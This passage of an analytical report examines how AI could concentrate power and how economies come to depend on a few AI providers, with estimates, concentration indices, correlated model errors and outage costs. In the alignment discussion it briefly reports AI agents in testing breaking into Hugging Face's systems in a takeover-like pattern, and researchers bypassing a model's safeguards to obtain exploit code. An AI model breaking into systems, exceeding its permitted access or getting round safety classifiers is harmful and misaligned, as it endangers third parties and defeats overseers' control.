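*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay republished in October 2026, criticises estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. It appeared before the 23% estimate, but its central objection applies here too. People tend to trust a number more than a verbal judgement because most published probabilities come from a tested method. Estimates of existential risk from AI don't, and the essay concludes that they mislead policymakers. It adds that a government which imposes costly policies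 must be able to explain its reasons to the public, which it can't do by citing a forecaster's intuition.

The essay doesn't reject all forecasting. One of its writers advises the Forecasting Research Institute's long-running panel of AI experts and considers that work extremely valuable.

Dividing the estimate into routes answers part of this criticism. A reader who thinks governments are too slow to restrain AI companies can raise the 8% without changing the other figures, which would be impossible with a single figure for "AI doom". Policymakers can also examine the reasons given for each route. However, the routes don't show that the author is good at assigning probabilities to such events, and no one can show that for events that have never happened.

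Readers can reasonably treat the 23% as one informed person's opinion. It is more useful for comparing the routes than for its exact value, because a tendency to guess too high or too low would affect all the routes and partly cancel out.

### Removing the conditions

A policymaker doesn't know whether superintelligence will arrive or alignment will be solved, and so needs a probability that doesn't assume either. Call the two conditions together C, and call the event that fewer than 25 people control the future E. Then

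P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(not C) × P(E given not C)

If C has a 50% chance of being true, the first part is 0.5 × 23% = 11.5%. This isn't yet the answer, because E might also happen when C is false. There are two ways for C to be false, and each needs its own estimate. In this example, only the 23% comes from nonplus and the other inputs are invented:

| What happens this century | Chance of this | Chance of E if it happens | Contribution |
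|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, alignment solved | 50% | 23% | 11.5% |
| Superintelligence, alignment not solved | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| No superintelligence | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Total | 100% | | 13.2% |

The 50% in the first row comes from multiplying an assumed 80% chance of superintelligence by an assumed 62.5% chance that alignment is solved if superintelligence happens.

Forecasts of advanced AI offer some guidance on the first of these. *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 75% chance by 2045. Superintelligence would probably come later because it is a higher standard, but the 23% figure covers the period up to the end of the century.

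Sources disagree more about alignment. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, estimates a roughly even chance that AI takes over if people build it as fast and as easily as they can. Part of his evidence is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. In his view, the agents' behaviour followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents in this incident acted of their own volition.

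The first row would fall to 0.8 × 0.5 × 23% = 9.2% if alignment had only a 50% chance of being solved, and rise to 16.6% if it had a 90% chance. Better alignment can therefore increase the probability that a few people take control, because AI that reliably obeys its owners is more useful to someone who wants to seize power. But it would also reduce the chance that AI takes control from everyone, so this doesn't make alignment research harmful.

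The 5% in the second row is lower than the 23% because a small group would struggle to stay in power using AI that doesn't do what its owners intend. The group might seize power with the AI's help and later lose control of the AI. Whether this counts as E depends on whether "end up controlling" means at any time or permanently.

In the last row, the 1% applies only to control of humanity's future. Without superintelligence, AI could still help a president weaken the courts or an autocrat watch the population. The probability of harm within single countries could be high in all three rows, and the 23% does not estimate it.

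### Errors in multiplying stages

Forecasters often estimate how likely a route is by dividing it into stages and multiplying their probabilities. For a route like D2, the stages might be that a government gets exclusive access to the best AI, its leader tries to use it against rivals, and the courts and the army fail to stop the leader. If each stage has a probability of 30%, the estimate for the whole route is 0.3³ = 2.7%.

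This is correct only if the stages are independent or if each probability already takes the earlier stages into account. Suppose the country is equally likely to have strong or weak institutions. With strong institutions each stage has a 10% chance, and with weak ones a 50% chance, so the average for each stage is still 30%. But the chance that all three happen is

(0.1³ + 0.5³) / 2 = 6.3%

This is more than twice the earlier result. The same weak institutions make every stage more likely, so a leader who has completed two stages is probably in a country where the third is easy too.

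The number of stages also affects the result. If each stage has a probability of 80%, a route with five stages has a 33% chance of being completed, and a route with ten has an 11% chance. A sceptic can make almost anything seem impossible by adding stages, because few people will give a stage a probability of 99%, even when it almost always follows from the one before.

Leaving out a route lowers the estimate as well. Someone who adds up the probabilities of every route they can think of has given all other routes a probability of zero. Adding Kaplan and Garrick's category of "other", described earlier, corrects this, although its probability can only be a guess.

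Other errors make estimates too high, such as counting the same scenario under two routes. For instance, a president and a company executive might seize power together, and the executive might later push the president out. An analyst could count this under both D2 and the company routes.

Vivid stories can also make an event seem more likely than it is. In 1983, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported an experiment with professional forecasters. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another judged the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though an invasion of Poland was only one of the events that could lead to a suspension. For the same reason, a detailed account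 of how a president takes control of an army of robots may seem more likely than a bare statement that someone seizes power.

There is no general rule for which errors are larger. A forecaster can look for them by estimating the total probability before listing any routes, then comparing that estimate with the sum of the routes' probabilities. If the sum is much higher, some routes probably overlap or were rated too likely because they are vivid. If the sum is much lower, the forecaster may have left routes out or treated related stages as independent.

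Uncertainty also grows with each multiplication. If a route has four stages, each with a best estimate of 30% and a plausible range from 15% to 60%, the best estimate for the route is 0.8%. The result is 0.05% if every stage is at its lowest value and 13% if every stage is at its highest. A wide range around the final estimate therefore reflects honest reporting more than poor work.

### Comparing the estimates

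The coup rate, the 18% from the Delphi survey and the 23% appear to disagree, but they are answers to different questions:

| Source | Figure | Event | Period | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup data from Powell and Thyne | About 0.7% | A coup removes the leader of a given country | One year | Average for 2011 to 2024 |
| Nord and colleagues | About 7% | A given country joins the list of autocratizers | One year | Not already on the list; 2025 only |
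| Saeri and colleagues | 18% | "Power centralization" causes catastrophic harm | Late 2025 to late 2030 | No new AI-specific measures |
| nonplus | About 23% | Fewer than 25 people control humanity's future | No short deadline | Superintelligence this century and solved alignment |
| AI Futures Project | 2% to 20% | A chief executive uses AI to become a dictator | No short deadline | AI itself doesn't take over |

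The probability of a successful coup is much higher for the world as a whole than for a single country. Eighteen successful coups in 14 years is a rate of about 0.7% per country per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one somewhere in the world in a given year is about 72%, if coups are independent.

The 18% estimate covers a much shorter period than the 23% estimate, but a much broader event. A $100 billion loss in 2029 could count only towards the 18%, while 20 people taking control of the world in 2060 would count only towards the 23%. Someone could accept both estimates and also expect ordinary coups to remain rare, without contradiction.

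The estimates do constrain each other where they cover overlapping events. Someone who accepts the 18% estimate can't give a higher probability to 20 people taking over the world before late 2030, assuming governments add no AI-specific measures.

Some forecasts are too vague for this kind of comparison. For example, *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives a probability of more than 50% that stable autocracy is the "default attractor" of the current trajectory. This could mean that most countries become autocracies, that one world autocracy emerges, or only that events are heading that way but people could still change their course. The forecast has no date, so no future event could clearly prove it wrong.

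The forecasting tournaments mentioned earlier defined an AI catastrophe clearly, by the number of deaths, but a small group could take control of the world without killing anyone. The low probabilities participants gave are therefore not evidence that concentration of power is unlikely.

A better question would be about a smaller event that someone can check within a few years. One example is "By the end of 2030, will any country deploy armed robots to police protests without a human officer legally responsible for each use of force?" Forecasters could build a track record on questions like this, but they would still have to judge how much each event changes the chance of a larger loss of control.

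### What should change the estimate

An observation should raise an estimate if it is more likely in a world that is heading towards concentrated power than in one that isn't. Suppose someone starts at 13%, roughly the total calculated above, and sees something that is three times as likely in the first kind of world. The new probability is

(0.13 × 3) / (0.13 × 3 + 0.87) = 31%

If the observation is equally likely in both worlds, the estimate should stay at 13%, however alarming the news is.

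Governments' announcements that they will automate their work should change the estimate of how likely AI is to concentrate state power very little, because they are easy to make and a government might make them only to appear modern. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* reports that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years. A Russian minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. It would be much stronger evidence if the Emirates met the deadline and the agents were doing work that officials had previously been able to refuse.

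The same article also describes a counterexample, a Chinese system called Zero Trust that compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The officials it monitored pressured local governments, which began to abandon it in 2019. This supports the view that a ruler's own staff can block automation that threatens them. If similar systems now survived such resistance, the estimate should rise.

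The risk from military automation depends more on the rules about which orders robots obey than on the number of robots. Davidson notes that under current law it may be legal to program military robots simply to follow the head of state's instructions. He also thinks a plotter would need to control only perhaps 10% of the force if the other robots were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. A law requiring every system to refuse illegal orders, and independent tests to confirm that they do, would lower the estimated risk, but a requirement to stay inactive when the law is unclear might not.

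Route A1 becomes more likely if an autocracy's best models overtake those from democracies and the lead keeps growing. Route D2 becomes more likely if an AI company provides a head of government with capabilities that the legislature and courts can't use or inspect. The V-Dem scores for legislative constraints are also relevant to D2, particularly in countries with leading AI companies, because a weak legislature is less able to demand access or investigate.

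The speed of adoption affects almost every route to concentrated state power. *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that, once AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, it will take less than ten years to actually do half of them, and a 25% chance that it will take less than three. Slow adoption gives voters more chances to intervene, since most democracies hold at least two national elections in ten years, but some hold none in three.

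## How does a society come to depend on a few AI providers?

A hospital that buys an AI tool to summarise patients' notes has a contract only with the company that sells the tool. But like the bank described earlier, it also depends on that company's chain of suppliers, and may not know who most of them are.

### The supply chain

| Layer | What it supplies | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Machines that print circuits on silicon | ASML for the most advanced machines |
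| Chips | Processors that train and run models | Nvidia (design), TSMC (manufacture) |
| Cloud | Rented servers in data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google |
| Models | AI that other companies use through an API | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| Applications | Products for particular tasks | Thousands of sellers |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips. The market-research firm TrendForce estimated that Taiwan's TSMC earned about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in mid-2025. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers buy, although Google and Amazon design their own.

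Cloud computing is less concentrated. Synergy Research Group put Amazon's share of spending on cloud infrastructure at 29% in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%. The 88% mentioned earlier for models is made up of 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. That estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

Failures take effect at different speeds in different layers of the AI supply chain. Customers of a large cloud company would notice within seconds if it failed, but if ASML stopped work tomorrow, every existing data centre would keep running, and the main damage would be slower growth over several years.

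The application layer looks the most competitive, but different products can depend on the same supplier. Suppose the hospital buys its scheduling tool from a second company, partly as a precaution. If both tools send their requests to the same model, a failure of that model stops both. Even if the models differ, they may run in the same cloud.

An application can depend on a less visible supplier. According to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, the company behind the AI coding tool Cursor built its own model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. A customer who chose Composer 2 to avoid relying on an outside developer would still have relied on Moonshot's work.

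Customers can't always find such links. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the exam answers of a Google model and one from the company Writer. When both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

Suppliers can also depend on one another. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed his AI company xAI in February 2026 and bought the coding tool Cursor in August. Cursor offers Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. A dispute between SpaceX and Anthropic could therefore affect both Cursor and Claude.

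### Why there are so few suppliers

A developer must spend heavily on a frontier model before any customer pays for it. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training and $100 a year to serve each customer. With one million customers, its first-year cost is $1,100 per customer, but with ten million it is $200. A developer with more customers can therefore charge less or spend more on its next model.

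Computing power is also scarce, and companies reserve it years ahead. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that the start-up Reflection agreed to pay SpaceX's AI division $150 million a month through 2029 for access to one of its data centres. If Reflection pays the full amount from July 2026, the total will be about $6.3 billion. The deal adds a competing model developer, but Reflection gets its computing power from the same source as its rivals.

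Once customers have chosen a provider, they adapt their work to it. They write instructions that suit one model, connect it to their databases and test the results. Some also fine-tune the model, training it further on their own examples. When OpenAI retires a model, fine-tuned versions of it stop working too, as TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) explains. The customer keeps the examples but has to repeat the training and the tests.

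Moving large amounts of data between clouds is harder still. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch provider in a year. Some customers may stay because they are satisfied, so this figure alone doesn't show that those who stay are unable to leave.

People can also lose the skills they would need to work without AI. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients might explain part of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, they are a weaker substitute for AI than a hospital might assume when it first buys the system.

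### A concentration index and what it leaves out

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With shares in percentage points, a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Four firms with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market score

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives more weight to large firms. Four equal firms would score 2,500. The US government's 2023 merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. By Menlo's estimates for the model layer, the three largest developers contribute 2,770. The remaining 12% of the market adds at most 144, so the index is between 2,770 and 2,914.

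The index does not measure how long customers take to replace a supplier. Suppose the four-firm market has 1,000 customers, each of whom can move to another firm in ten minutes. If the largest firm fails, 400 customers lose ten minutes each, or about 67 hours in total. A second market has 1,000 customers and ten equal firms, so its index is only 1,000, but moving takes six months. If one firm fails there, 100 customers lose six months each, or 50 years in total. Customers in the less concentrated market lose more than 6,000 times as much time.

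Market share still matters, because customers can move in ten minutes only if the other firms have room for them. In the first market, the three remaining firms would have to serve two-thirds more customers. In the second, the nine remaining firms would have to serve only 11% more. When computing power is scarce, the other firms may not have enough spare capacity to take on a large provider's customers.

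The result also depends on which layer the analyst measures. If four application sellers each have 25% of a market, the index for applications is 2,500. If three of them use the same model and the fourth uses another, the index for models is 75² + 25² = 6,250. If both models run in one cloud, the index for cloud computing is 10,000.

A direct measure of dependency would compare the time an organisation needs to replace a service with the time it can manage without one. A hospital that needs a day to switch models has some margin if its staff can work on paper for two days, but none if they can manage for only an hour. An organisation that can't afford a replacement also remains dependent, however quickly it could install one.

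### Four ways dependency turns into harm

| Way | What happens | Does the service stop? | Usual warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | A fault or cyberattack disables the service | Yes | None |
| Withdrawal | A provider or government ends access | Yes, for the customers affected | From none to several months |
| Changed terms or prices | The service costs more, changes or comes with new conditions | No | Often months |
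| Shared flaw | Every user gets the same kind of wrong result | No | None, and users may not notice |

A provider that uses the threat of withdrawal as leverage is trying to get customers to accept new terms, and they may agree because they can't leave quickly.

Terms can also change when a provider retires an old model. In June 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5 mini and several other models. The replacement it recommends for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for the text customers send and 2.5 times as much for the text they receive. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. A company that sends a billion tokens a month and receives 100 million would pay $1,500 with the replacement, up from $450 with GPT-5 mini. TecAdmin points out that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, may be good enough for simple work. It would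 cost the same company only $150, so a forced change can save money if a cheaper model passes the customer's tests.

Some changes are harder to notice because the customer's software keeps working. From 1 December 2026, Google automatically sends requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The answers, speed and cost can all change. A customer who has checked the old model's medical summaries for errors would need to check the new model's too.

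Governments can cut off access to AI at several layers, including chips and models. UA.News reports that the US Commerce Department has announced a rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. Two US House committees proposed in a report to ban Chinese-developed models from federal computer systems and from work on federal contracts. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models. A law can stop a company from using a model even if the company runs it on its own servers, where nobody can switch it off remotely.

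### OpenAI and Cursor

The clearest recent case of a provider choosing to withdraw its models followed SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a coding tool. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI announced that it intended to end its contract with Cursor and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, about 11 weeks, but said it would not provide future models to Cursor.

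OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not be confident SpaceX would obey its terms of service. It said that Twitter, after Musk acquired it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI. OpenAI also wanted to be sure that customers would follow its rules when using Astra, its upcoming model.

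Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". In a statement quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, he said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. He had a reason to make the loss sound small, and even if his figure is right, a 5% average could include companies that used OpenAI's models for nearly everything.

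Those companies would have had alternatives. Developers could have used their own OpenAI accounts inside Cursor, or reached the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. But the market-research firm IDC (2026) noted that a developer's own account would not replace the way Cursor selects models, routes requests and handles billing. IDC also expected Cursor to become more dependent on Anthropic. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Anthropic promised to keep increasing its computing power for Claude in Cursor. Customers can therefore end their dependence on one provider by depending more on another.

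OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. On 12 November, it extended Cursor's access without naming a new end date. SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build on 30 November, and two days later OpenAI announced a new agreement to keep its models available in it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement also includes stronger protections governing how customers may use OpenAI's models and their outputs.

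The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) notes that neither company disclosed the financial terms. OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. According to Clubic, the news site TechCrunch guessed that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to gain OpenAI as a data-centre customer. It is therefore unclear whether the threat of a cutoff won OpenAI better terms or OpenAI found that leaving would cost it too much.

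This wasn't the first such dispute. AI Central's *Access Revoked* describes how Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access after finding that OpenAI employees had used Claude for internal comparisons before a major launch. In all three cases the customer was, or seemed about to become, part of a competitor. A hospital is much less likely to lose access for that reason, but its software supplier might.

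### When everyone uses the same algorithm

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual comparison is with farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every farmer plants the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can do harm even without an unexpected shock, and even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

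In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates using either its own recruiters or an algorithm from a single vendor. The two firms' recruiters make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. One of several hundred candidates is outstanding and worth 100 to whichever firm hires her, while the others are worth nothing extra. Recruiters rank her first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. When a ranking misses her, it places her too low for either firm to reach. The table gives a firm's average gain:

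| | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm uses recruiters** | 42 | 36 |
| **This firm uses the algorithm** | 56 | 40 |

Each firm gains more by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, each gains 40 on average, compared with 42 if both keep their recruiters. Two independent teams of recruiters both miss the best candidate only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), while two firms using the same algorithm both miss her 20% of the time, because they make the same mistakes.

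Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect, as long as the rankings meet two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in either ranking must still be better on average than its second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

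In the example, both firms would choose the algorithm and end up worse off only if it found the best candidate between 75% and 84% of the time. Above 84%, both would do better with the algorithm than with their recruiters. Below 75%, a firm whose rival used the algorithm would do better to keep its recruiters.

Other theorists doubt that the losses are large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies a more general hiring market in which firms follow shared advice or their own interests. It finds that the loss of overall welfare is at most a factor of two, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk in such markets. But a factor of two would still be a serious loss in a hospital, and the result concerns hiring, where a firm that misses one candidate can usually hire another.

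A shared system can also combine several algorithms. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that an optimal combination performs at least as well as separate firms using different algorithms, because it can use all the information those algorithms have. In its simulations, the combined system did best and a single shared algorithm did worst. This defence of shared systems works only if the combined algorithms make different mistakes.

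### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues tested this on two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, from the platform Hugging Face, they compared 349 language models on 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected if wrong answers were picked at random. In the second, Stanford's HELM, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, and the rate was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

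Models can agree on errors more often than the random rate without sharing a defect, because some wrong answers are tempting and people might agree on them too. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed on errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. A model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5 points more often. A customer who replaces one leading model with another company's may therefore gain less variety than expected.

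The same people can bear the consequences repeatedly. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call this outcome homogenization and suggest it can arise when decision-makers share data or models. Kim and colleagues used real CVs to simulate hiring by 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly selected language model, around 20% received none. Some of these applicants may have been rejected correctly because they were unsuitable for the job.

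Later studies have found similar patterns in other kinds of work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because all forecasters tend to miss surprising events.

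Average correlations can also understate how often all models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often 15 frontier models were all wrong on the same question. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs of models predicted a rate of 0.11%. The actual rate was 3.3% (16 of 480 questions), about 30 times as high, and a gap remained when the comparison included only one model from each provider's family. The exact rate is uncertain because the count is small, but the low end of its 95% interval is still 1.9%.

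But the overlap between models' errors varies from pair to pair. On 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the error patterns of one cluster of models had an average correlation of 0.90, while the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by different models often failed on the same inputs, though some pairs overlapped much less. An organisation that wants one model to catch another's mistakes should therefore test the pair on its own work.

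A backup AI model from another company can keep a service running through an outage, even if it makes the same mistakes as the main model, as long as the two don't run on the same cloud provider. It gives much less protection against those shared mistakes, since it may confirm a wrong answer.

### Evidence of competition

The leading providers change quickly, which is the strongest reason to doubt that customers are trapped. Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share of businesses' spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Tunguz (2026), an investor, reports that xAI's models were processing nearly 6 trillion tokens a week by November 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The popularity of xAI's models collapsed early in 2026.

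These shifts show that buyers have a choice, but not that every existing customer can leave easily. OpenRouter's users can switch unusually easily because the service is designed for switching. In a 2025 Menlo survey, only 11% of teams had changed provider in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider. In a fast-growing market, new customers can greatly change market shares while most existing customers stay with their provider.

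Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give customers another way to avoid depending on a few providers. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. That lag hardly matters to a customer who needs only last year's quality, but it matters more to a company whose competitors use the newest models, or to a security team facing attackers who do.

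Many customers also use several providers. Most developers of AI applications keep a backup ready, and OpenAI's notice threatened only part of Cursor's service, partly because Cursor offers a variety of models. Using several providers makes it harder for any one model developer to raise prices or impose new conditions, but it protects customers less from a fault in a cloud that several developers share.

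An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep using the same version for as long as it likes. But it has to buy the chips and pay engineers to maintain the system and fix security problems. Many organisations will rent servers instead, which frees them from the model's developer but leaves them dependent on a cloud company.

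## How much harm would the loss of a provider do?

The harm from a provider's failure depends mainly on how much work relied on it, how much of that work people can still do, and how long the failure lasts.

### A simple loss model

A rough estimate can start from the formula

L = V × s × d + K

V is the daily value of the work that relies on the provider, and s is the share of that value that customers still lose after they turn to substitutes. The failure lasts d days, and K is the knock-on loss to others, for example when a factory stops because its supplier can't process orders.

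Suppose that work worth $1 billion a day relies on a provider that fails for 18 days, with no knock-on losses. If customers lose 30% of the work's value, the total loss is $1 billion × 0.30 × 18 = $5.4 billion. If better substitutes reduce that share to 5%, the loss falls by five-sixths, to $0.9 billion, even though the failure lasts just as long.

V is the value of the work that losing the provider would put at risk, which can exceed the provider's revenue. A law firm might pay $20 for AI that helps it prepare a contract worth $5,000 in fees, and if the AI fails on the day of signing, those fees are at risk. V excludes work that can wait, which many employees use AI for.

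The share s is easiest to estimate when people go back to working without AI. If AI raises output per hour by a proportion g, workers who lose it produce 1/(1 + g) of what they produced with it, so

s = 1 − 1/(1 + g)

The British Chambers of Commerce (BCC) has published two scenarios for 2030 that give values for g. ABC Money's *BCC says wider AI adoption could lift UK GDP more than 10%* (2026) reports that AI raises productivity by 35% across 4% of work tasks in the moderate scenario, and by 57% across 12% of tasks in the high one. If the workers are still employed and have kept their old skills, the corresponding values of s are 26% and 36%.

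In practice the share lost, s, changes during a failure. If customers lose 30% for the first three days, 10% for the next five and 2% for the last ten, the $5.4 billion loss falls to $1.6 billion. Some of that loss is only delayed work, since a designer who misses a week may catch up by working overtime. Other losses are permanent, such as an airline's unsold seats on a flight that has already left.

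Losing a provider would probably still do little harm to most of the economy. In a 2026 British government survey cited by ABC Money, 32% of businesses used at least one AI technology, twice the share of a year earlier. Only 14% considered AI tools highly or critically important to their operations.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity.

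On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included foreigners inside the United States, among them Anthropic employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer, including Americans.

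The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter on requests, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

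Access returned in stages:

- **26 June:** the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again.
- **30 June:** it lifted the export controls on Fable 5.
- **1 July:** Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services. Customers who reached the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer.

Fable 5 was therefore unavailable for 18 full days, as long as in the worked example. But the loss was probably far below $5.4 billion. The models were only three days old, so few customers could have rebuilt important work around them. All of Anthropic's other models also stayed available, so customers could return to the ones they had used the week before, often without changing supplier or contract. *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) judged the disruption minimal because Fable had been out for only a few days.

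Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what the suspension cost. If customers had relied on Fable for work worth $50 million a day and lost 5% of that value by returning to older models, the loss would have been $45 million. Both inputs are guesses, but even if the true values were each three times as high, the loss would have been only about $400 million.

The clearest complaint came from about 100 security leaders, who asked the government to reverse the decision, as Stan (2026) reports in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*. They argued that it disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its own model, GLM-5.2. For Fable, their argument is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same work. It is more persuasive for Mythos, which Anthropic says finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other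 model. Mythos had very few users, but they may have lost a tool with no equivalent.

The service was also more restricted when it returned. The new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests and sends them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Until 7 July, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that a benchmarking group, BridgeMind, repeated its tests after the return and found that Fable's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9. Nobody has independently verified this result. If it is even partly right, an estimate that stops on 1 July misses some of the harm. Mythos customers waited longer. TechRadar's *Why governance and visibility are the real defense against AI sovereignty risks* notes that one of the two models remained limited to a small number of approved US organisations after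 the controls ended.

Customers couldn't just switch to OpenAI for the newest models. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026) reports that the US government held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models for 12 days, until 9 July. For a few days at the end of June, therefore, neither company's newest models were generally available. Customers could still use older models, so they lost quality more than service.

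### What larger failures have cost

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on many businesses' computers, distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's count. Customers couldn't switch to another security product because their computers wouldn't start.

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates a direct loss of $5.4 billion to the 500 largest US companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. The worked example gives the same figure by coincidence. Parametrix, an insurance company that monitors cloud services, published its estimate only five days after the CrowdStrike update, so the figure comes from a model rather than from companies' accounts. It covers lost revenue and added expenses, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. The estimated losses were $1.94 billion in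 health care, $1.15 billion in finance and $0.86 billion for airlines.

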